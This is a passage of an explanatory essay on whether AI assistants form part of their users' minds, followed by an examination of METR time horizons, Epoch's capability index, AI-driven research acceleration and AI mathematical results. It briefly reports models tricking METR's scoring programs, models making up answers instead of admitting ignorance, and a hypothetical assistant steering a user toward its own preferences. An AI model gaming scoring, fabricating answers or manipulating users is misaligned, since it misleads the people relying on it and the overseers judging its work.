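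No single verdict applies to the whole drafting assistant because its material comes from three sources. The tenant supplied the fact that the flat has two rooms, a background process inferred the dislike of confrontation, and the model composed the offer to meet the landlord halfway. Only the fact about the rooms meets the past-endorsement criterion.

Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs could be partly in their secretary or accountant, and that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires. An agent that reorders the same coffee each month resembles that waiter, since it acts on a preference the tenant already has. Choosing an insurer is different, because the tenant had no preference among insurers for the agent to hold. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) classify handing over a whole task and getting back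 the result as outsourcing rather than extension. Clark's later view also counts against extension here. In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, he writes that thinking is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", with the brain as its most active part, whereas the tenant may be asleep while the agent compares policies.

### The trouble with automatic endorsement

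In a later version of the conditions, which Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark explains that what a person retrieves "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", unlike the opinions of other people. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook this way because he wrote it. An assistant can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, so a sensible user checks what it says, at least when the answer matters. That user is treating the answer like another person's opinion, so it fails the condition. The condition is met when a user sends every draft the assistant writes without reading it. Under the thesis, then, an assistant seems to count as part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's.

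Nyholm (2023) discusses an extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won four of five games against the Go champion Lee Sedol. An employee of its developer, DeepMind, placed the stones where the program recommended. He consulted it before every move, got its answer without difficulty and accepted it. Nyholm asks whether he had thereby gained the ability to beat Lee Sedol. It would be strange to say he had, although he met three of the four conditions about as well as anyone could. Clark and Chalmers might reply that a few games don't amount to constant use, but he could have followed the program's recommendations for ten years without understanding its moves any better.

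Reading the condition less strictly removes part of the difficulty. People check their own memories too. Someone who isn't sure whether they locked the door goes back to look, and nobody concludes that their memory is outside their mind. So a fair test is whether the user checks the assistant about as often as they would check a memory. The answer may depend on the subject, and Clark and Chalmers accept that one person can rely on another in the required way "in specific domains". A tenant might reasonably accept the end date of the lease from an assistant that reads it out of the tenancy agreement, but should not accept its opinion on whether to pay 12 per cent more. On this reading, some of an assistant's records could be part of the user's mind, but its advice would not be.

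This seems the most defensible way to apply the 1998 conditions, but it is demanding for the user. People often feel unsure of a shaky memory and so know to check it, but a wrong date in a draft looks just like a right one. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) also cites studies showing that people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations become worse at detecting errors. It warns of "cognitive surrender", in which a person hands over judgement without reflecting on it.

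### Ways of keeping the checks

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, using an assistant carefully is part of thinking well, much like learning when to distrust one's own memory. People would need new habits, such as testing an assistant on questions they can already answer and noting which subjects it gets wrong.

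Such habits can partly reconcile checking with automatic endorsement, because the checking happens earlier. Otto was careful when he wrote in his notebook, so he doesn't scrutinise it in the street. A tenant who has tested an assistant on 50 dates from their own documents may be justified in accepting the 51st without checking it. But the assistant may later change. A user who had tested ChatGPT's memory in May 2026 would have had to test it again after the June update.

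Gutoreva and colleagues instead treat checking as part of the system. They want people and AI to regulate each other. The AI would justify its answers, signal its uncertainty and draw on diverse sources, while the person would keep responsibility for goals and values. A brain also catches its own errors, so on this view checking an assistant's work need not mean that the assistant is outside the person's mind. But people also check their colleagues' work. If checking does not rule out being part of a person's mind, something else has to explain why a colleague is not part of it.

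One candidate is control over when to look something up. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, came to it by building Digital Andy, a language model connected to a store of 58 of Clark's publications, almost 980,000 words in all. In one version, they cut the text into 7,931 paragraphs. When a user asked a question, an app found the 20 paragraphs closest to it in meaning and gave them to the model with the question. This is roughly how an assistant retrieves facts about its user. The retrieved paragraphs let the model answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, which it otherwise had no information about.

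In the lead author's view, the store probably did not extend the model as the notebook extends Otto, because Otto decides to open his notebook, while the app searched the store and the model only received the results. Not all three authors agree on how much this matters. The problem would not arise for newer systems in which the model itself decides when to search.

The same reasoning, first applied to the model, also applies to the person using it. A tenant who searches a note store is in Otto's position. A tenant whose assistant silently adds "dislikes confrontation" to a request is closer to Digital Andy, because other software has chosen what will shape the result. The case for counting an assistant as part of its user's mind is therefore stronger if the user decides which memories to call up than if the assistant anticipates every need, even though anticipating every need would be more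 convenient.

Smart and colleagues also consider a version of Inga who remembers the museum's address but uses a notebook anyway. If she relies on it as Otto does, they see no reason to treat her differently from him. So a person can have an extended mind without losing any ability. If she reads the notebook but then goes by her own memory, the notebook plays no part in her belief.

### Loss on removal

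Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an "AI extender" as an outside system coupled to a person to aid or improve their thinking, where losing the system removes all of its benefit or more. Their definition does not include automatic endorsement. Suppose a tenant's letters would earn 5 marks out of 10 before the tenant had used an assistant and 8 with it. If the letters fall back to 5 when the assistant is gone, the tenant has lost the whole benefit. If they fall to 4, the tenant has lost more than the benefit, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy. If they fall only to 6, the tenant has learned something from the assistant.

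Their main example is translation. A person who feeds a novel into the machine and takes the result has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the result and picks up better turns of phrase has internalised part of it. Extension lies in between. The translator decides which passages to give the machine, learns where it fails and corrects what makes no sense, and the two together may do better than either could alone. Checking is then part of what makes the machine an extension, which is almost the reverse of Clark's condition.

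Losing an ability when a system is removed isn't enough to make the system part of a person's mind, because removing a scaffold causes the same loss. The man who placed AlphaGo's stones would have lost all the playing strength the program gave him if it had stopped, and anyone who relies on an adviser would lose that help if the adviser stopped answering the phone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition excludes such cases by requiring close coupling with a system that doesn't act on its own, though they admit that the line is sometimes blurry. The definition is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant, since it draws attention to what they could do without it.

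### An attempt to measure integration

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, tries to replace judgement about coupling with measurement. Zhao holds that an assistant stops being a mere model of its user, and becomes part of the user's thinking, when three criteria are met together:

- **Bidirectional adaptation:** The assistant learns how this user makes decisions, and the user comes to think in ways that depend on this assistant. Zhao suggests a minimum of six months. Removing the assistant must do more harm than exchanging it for an equivalent one.
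- **Functional equivalence:** Judges in a blind test can't tell the assistant's output from the user's. It also copes with unfamiliar problems about as consistently as the user does, and its internal representations preserve relations that matter to the user, such as which options seem alike.
- **Causal coupling:** A change in the assistant changes what this particular user goes on to think or do.

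Causal coupling requires that if an experimenter sets the assistant to some state a′, the probabilities of the user's next states change. Formally, P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) must differ from P(Hₜ₊₁), where Hₜ is the user's state at time t and Aₜ is the assistant's. Researchers could test this by altering assistants at random. Functional equivalence requires the assistant to come within a set margin of the human score. If people predict their own schedule for the next day with 75 per cent accuracy, and the margin is 8 per cent of that score, the assistant must reach 69 per cent.

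None of the criteria mentions endorsement, so a user who checks everything can qualify, and so can one whom the assistant is leading astray. An assistant that steadily pushed a tenant towards its own preferences would show strong causal coupling, and a user and a chatbot that fed each other's delusions would adapt to each other very well. Zhao proposes a way to tell integration from loss of skill. In integration, the person and the assistant together perform at least as well as the person once did alone, while in loss of skill, both the pair and the person alone get worse at new problems.

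An assistant also comes closer to functional equivalence by imitating its user. One that noticed a clause the tenant would have missed would be more useful but further from meeting the criterion. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, by contrast, want extenders to give people abilities that no brain has.

Zhao is unclear about whether today's assistants count as part of a person's mind. Zhao requires all the criteria to be met, but also gives a scale from 0 to 4 and places the boundary between tool and mind at level 2, where mutual adaptation begins. Personal AI assistants are at level 2, so they qualify by the scale but fail the criteria, which include functional equivalence, reached only at level 3. The scale also excludes notebooks, the theory's original example, placing them at level 0 as mere tools because they don't adapt to their owners.

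The measurements also depend on an assumption that critics of the extended mind reject. Zhao assumes that a coupled system has a mental function if it reproduces all the behaviour belonging to that function. Adams and Aizawa think it also needs meaning that doesn't depend on convention. Zhao says it would count against the assumption if an assistant matched its user on familiar tasks but failed on related ones that the user finds easy. If the assistant succeeded on the related tasks too, Adams and Aizawa could still reject the assumption, because they never claimed that a lack of such meaning had to show in behaviour.

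### What turns on the label

Whether an assistant is part of a person's mind can affect who is responsible when something goes wrong. Twin Otto has a false belief about the museum. In the same way, if an assistant's memory is part of the tenant's mind, a wrong end date for the lease is the tenant's own mistake. If it is not, the tenant has received bad information from a product, and the company that made it may be responsible. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that firms could exploit this. Where the law forbids an autonomous system to do a job, a firm could employ a person "extended" by the same system and leave that person responsible.

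Calling an assistant part of the user's mind can also benefit the user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that whatever an extended person creates should belong to that person, and they ask whether removing an extender for an exam might be unethical. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

Much of what a prospective user wants to know doesn't depend on whether the assistant counts as part of their mind. A good letter to the landlord is good whoever or whatever did the thinking. Users also risk becoming dependent on the assistant in either case, and Clark himself, according to New Scientist, worries that people who extend their minds through online AI services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable. Rupert discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of elderly people who manage well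 at home but badly in an institution, because their homes are full of things that remind them what to do. Dennett says that moving them separates them from large parts of their minds, while on Rupert's account they lose only external support for their thinking. Their families have the same reason to leave the reminders in place on either account.

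## Measuring how fast AI capability is growing

Whether AI will surpass human intelligence depends on what AI can do and how quickly that is changing, not on where a person's mind ends. Kurzweil's forecast rests largely on the price of computing, which is an input to AI development rather than a measure of capability. The best-known graphs of capability come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research institute. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, and Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score. Both graphs rise steeply and are easy to misread.

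### Timing people, then testing models

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

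To measure how long a task is, METR first times people doing it. It hires software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using an ordinary average. None of these people have seen the project before, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code.

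Next, the model attempts each task six times, with the same instructions and with tools for running code, and a program scores the results. METR's staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

A model can also score too well because its training data included the answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this in other benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. On SWE-bench, a popular test of repairing software, models can often identify the faulty file from just a description of the problem. They do this far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they remember the benchmark's projects. METR reduces this risk by keeping some of its tasks private. But developers now train models on huge numbers of tasks that a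 program can score, and a program can score every task in METR's original suite. Even a task that a model has never seen may therefore resemble its training more than ordinary work does.

The tasks also come mostly from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, including self-driving cars and operating a computer, with less detailed data. Horizons grew at similar rates in many of these areas, but from very different levels. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of one to three minutes when using an airline's booking page, a task closer to a personal assistant's work.

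### One model's curve

No model succeeds at every task up to a certain length and fails at everything longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success probability = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is σ(0), or 50 per cent. Halving the task's length increases the number inside σ by β. A large β means the model is nearly certain to complete tasks much shorter than its horizon, while a small β means it still fails at many of them.

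Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, joined METR's graph in February 2026 with a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50 per cent success and 63 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two numbers fix the whole curve:

1. For a probability of 80 per cent, x must be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386.
2. Getting from 14.5 hours (870 minutes) down to 63 minutes takes log₂(870/63) = 3.79 halvings.
3. So β is 1.386/3.79, or about 0.37.
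4. For a probability of 99 per cent, x must be ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.595, which takes about 12.55 halvings.
5. Halving 14.5 hours 12.55 times leaves about 9 seconds.

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting on March 3. Two days later, Cotra (2026) put the 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the 80 per cent horizon stays at 63 minutes, β rises to 0.39 and the 99 per cent horizon rises to about 13 seconds.

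The 9-second and 13-second figures come from a fitted curve, not from direct measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the middle and the top separately, and a model that improves at very long tasks can appear to become less reliable at short ones. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and that far fewer than 1 per cent of them could be faulty. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

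The 99 per cent horizon also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which success decays exponentially with task length. On that curve, a 50 per cent horizon of 14.5 hours implies a 99 per cent horizon of 13 minutes instead of 9 seconds. But it also implies an 80 per cent horizon of 4.7 hours, more than four times METR's figure, so the curve fits this model's results badly.

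The low β does show that task length is a weak guide to whether Opus 4.6 will succeed. On the February figures, it has a 68 per cent chance of completing a task a quarter as long as its horizon, and a 32 per cent chance of completing one four times as long as its horizon. Much of this unpredictability comes from differences between tasks of the same length. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks a model reliably completes can therefore rely on it much more than its 50 per cent horizon suggests.

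How much reliability a person needs depends on how easily they can check the result. A tenant can read a draft letter and throw it away, so an assistant whose drafts are good half the time may still be useful. An agent that gives notice on the flat has to be right nearly every time. METR thinks some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98 per cent or higher.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

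When METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, on an axis where each equal step is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizons are growing exponentially. The speed of this growth is usually given as a doubling time. The growth factor over a year is 2 raised to the number of doubling times in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year, while a doubling time of 105 days, about half as long, gives 2^(365/105), or about 11 times. Because halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, modest disagreements about doubling time lead to large disagreements about yearly growth.

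The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for both sets. The yearly growth in the table is calculated from the doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Yearly growth | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth |
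|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row is the same for both sets partly because METR reused its old results for the oldest models instead of retesting them. In the later rows, the starting year affects the estimate more than the tasks do. The same graph can be used to call progress moderate, at 3.6 times a year, or explosive, at 17 times a year. Even careful summaries can mix up the periods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

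The same models also had different horizons on the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of the much older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Higher horizons for the newest models and lower ones for the oldest make the trend line steeper, which is why progress since 2023 looked faster in February than it had in December.

People had completed only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR used estimates of the human time for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high, recent models look better than they are, and part of the recent acceleration is not real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between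 two people would make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to better engineers, which could also change the doubling time.

The slope of the line is thus much better established than the position of any model on it, but equal steps along the line may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that could bend. For the models, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as difficult as tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most early chatbot progress, starting from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes, was within that easier range.

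The doubling time can also be used to estimate how long users may have to wait for reliability. If each new model's success curve keeps the same shape but shifts towards longer tasks, the best model's success rate on a given task will rise from 50 per cent today to 80 per cent after 3.79 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 16 months. Reaching 99 per cent would take another three years or so, if the curve is reliable at such high success rates. A reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, thought the 80 per cent horizon had already returned to its earlier, slower growth rate, which would make the wait longer.

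### Past 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and the best models failed few of the tasks. The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6, for which Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range runs from less than a day's work to more than a week's.

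METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast but have become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that call for judgement than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more of this work was needed.

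Forecasters often extend METR's trend line well past its longest tasks. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6. Models would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every 131 days, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months. It isn't clear what this extrapolation predicts, because every task in METR's earlier suites was self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve colleagues. METR points out that nobody has settled whether a model with a three-year horizon would replace an employee who has a manager's feedback or one who works entirely alone. Forecasts this far ahead also depend heavily on small assumptions. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing only the number that sets how quickly growth speeds up moves the arrival of fully automated programming from 2028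 to 2050.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. One extrapolation converts Epoch's scores into time horizons and puts the best models at 26.7 hours for 80 per cent success on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The extrapolation also grew much faster between June and October than OpenAI's figure did.

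Part of that gap arises because the best models on the graph are not always OpenAI's or Google's. When Naam corrects for this, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Requests inside a company can also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, which METR's tasks are not supposed to be. But these differences can't easily explain all of a factor of 33. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat 26.7 hours as the length of job that an office could give an assistant. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because METR never measured 26.7 hours at 80 per cent.

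### A single score for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by not using human time. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, so the index can keep rising after models have nearly perfect scores on any one of them. The method is similar to comparing students who sat different exams. If two groups of students share some exams, their results show which exams are harder, which allows comparisons between students who never took the same one. For each benchmark, a logistic curve gives a model's expected score at each level of the index.

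The points have no natural unit, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up. Epoch estimated in September that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals a little over four months of progress.

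An index that gains the same number of points each year can describe the same progress as a time horizon that doubles every few months, though it looks much less dramatic. METR's curve uses the logarithm of a model's horizon, h, so the model's position on that scale rises in a straight line while its horizon in hours grows exponentially. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this is a problem for anyone who says AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Each extra degree of temperature means the same amount of extra heat, but no scale of AI capability has steps that are known to be equal. A five-point gain on Epoch's index changes the expected score on each benchmark in a predictable way, but we don't know whether it is as large an improvement in ability as the previous five points.

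The objection applies more to the line's shape than to its direction. Researchers can still see that newer models do things older ones couldn't, and can still compare recent growth with earlier growth on the same scale. Epoch AI made that comparison and found that progress had sped up on three measures. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that models must solve without outside tools, showed no comparable speed-up, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

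A high score on the index also doesn't mean a model can do a job competently. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What keeps the line rising

A trend is safer to extend if its cause is likely to continue. Kurzweil attributes AI progress to cheaper computing, and for some years computing did seem to set the pace. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the computing used for AI and the time horizon both grew about three- to fourfold a year. But in 2024 and 2025 the horizon grew about tenfold a year, although the cost of computing rose no faster than before. The post infers that progress depends less on computing than people had believed. If so, a chart of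 how much computing a dollar buys leaves out an important reason models have improved.

Companies still need more chips, but according to the post, they probably can't keep adding them at the recent rate for more than a few years. By its estimate, doing so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Progress would then be slower and would have to come mostly from making models and chips more efficient.

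The most important question about the trend's future is whether AI is now speeding up its own development, as Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this so far. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the speedup.

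Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, though METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The remaining evidence includes a graph of Anthropic's scores over time. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that the points fit quite well with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be an acceleration, and it falls within METR's range. But a one-off jump from a new kind of model is much weaker evidence of a self-reinforcing process than a lasting doubling of speed.

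There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came largely from reinforcement learning, which could expand quickly because it started as a small share of the computing used in training. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training computing. The post's best guess early in 2026 was that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2027. Nothing METR or Epoch published by December 2026 shows that this slowdown has begun.

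### How forecasts have fared

Cotra knew the trend as well as almost anyone, but still made too low a forecast for 2026. On January 14, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about half the predicted year-end figure, and by March 5 Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. That single noisy measurement was a large part of the new evidence, though not the only reason for the revision.

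METR's first forecast also looks too slow. The 2025 paper extended the trend of seven-month doublings and predicted that AI would handle month-long tasks in 2030, a date METR still stood by in January 2026. Starting from the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, seven-month doublings would reach month-long tasks about two years sooner. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of that model's confidence interval, they would reach them around the start of 2029.

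Whether a forecast was too cautious or too bold can depend on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted that AI would soon speed up its own development. Mowshowitz judges that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. But Naam calculates that the task lengths the scenario implies, at 80 per cent success, are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. A forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence is open to the same dispute until someone specifies which tasks and which people to use for the comparison.

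## Judging whether AI surpasses human intelligence

People who say that AI will surpass human intelligence may mean that it will beat experts at particular tasks, beat them at nearly all mental tasks, or be able to replace people in open-ended work, where nobody has set the steps or defined exactly what a good result is. As of late 2026, the evidence is very strong for particular tasks, mixed for mental work as a whole and weak for replacement.

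A system can be good at every separate task and still be a poor replacement for a worker, because jobs involve sequences of tasks. If a project takes 20 steps, and a system gets each one right 97 per cent of the time but never notices its mistakes, it will finish the project without an error only about 54 per cent of the time. Someone also has to decide which 20 steps to take. But a system doesn't have to be better than a worker to replace them. A landlord might replace a letting agent with software that writes worse letters at a fiftieth of the price. Job losses are therefore poor evidence that AI has surpassed the people who lost their jobs.

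### Problems that people had not solved

The strongest results are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2. If this is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

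On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

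Other results came with less human guidance. Alpöge's expert work with Claude took months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They proved that a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). How much the agents did alone is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

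In computer science, an OpenAI model settled how fast the work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers must grow with n. The number of steps grows as n^2.25 (*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier, 2026), so doubling the size of the tables means about 4.8 times as much work, compared with 8 times for the method taught in schools. This contradicted the expectation of many researchers that the exponent would be 2. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

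Altman's test for superintelligence was whether AI made scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own. Nobody can show that humans could never have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but they had tried for more than 160 years. It is hard to think of a fairer test of finding proofs that AI has yet to pass.

Finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's work, though. Alpöge's proof has no human-readable version, since written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects the proof to stand but thinks that distilling its ideas will take years. Human experts have distilled the ideas in an AI proof of a weaker statement, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The weaker statement is only that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region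 where they could lie. Mathematicians still have most of the work ahead of them in understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true and what else follows from the reason.

### Examinations, and the people who sit them

Models have also improved quickly on examinations. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of specialist questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

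Probably no single person could come close to that score, because the questions come from fields that each take years to learn. But a specialist in ancient inscriptions might do better than the model on the questions about inscriptions. The score shows that the model can answer questions in more subjects than any individual can, but not that it outperforms the specialists in each subject.

The science test GPQA allows a more direct comparison, because experts answered questions in their own fields. Margondai and colleagues report that the experts scored 65 per cent in 2023, when the best model scored 39 per cent, and that models passed them within about a year. They also describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them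 use a search engine or consult colleagues. Doctors would normally do both with a difficult case, so the study doesn't show that a hospital would get better diagnoses by replacing its specialists.

### Guessing

An expert who doesn't know an answer can say so. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures whether models do the same. It asks them factual questions and looks at the ones each model fails to answer correctly. The model's "hallucination rate" is the share of these on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know.

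The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A high rate of guessing doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the other ten, giving about six wrong answers. A more cautious model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the other 60 gives about seven. Users of the first model get slightly fewer errors and far more correct answers. But when that model doesn't know something, it will usually make up an answer, and users can't easily tell which answers are made up.

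Margondai and colleagues count knowing the limits of one's knowledge among the advantages people still have over AI. They cite research suggesting that the usual methods of training and testing reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. The gap between 4 and 59 per cent suggests that developers can greatly reduce such guessing if they choose to. The figures also show that it doesn't disappear as models become more capable, since GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the top of Epoch's capability index. They don't include a rate for people, who also bluff, but an accountant who made up answers to half the questions they couldn't answer would lose most of their clients.

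### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do the work of a researcher. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, so that no agent could look up the findings. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and web access, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result.

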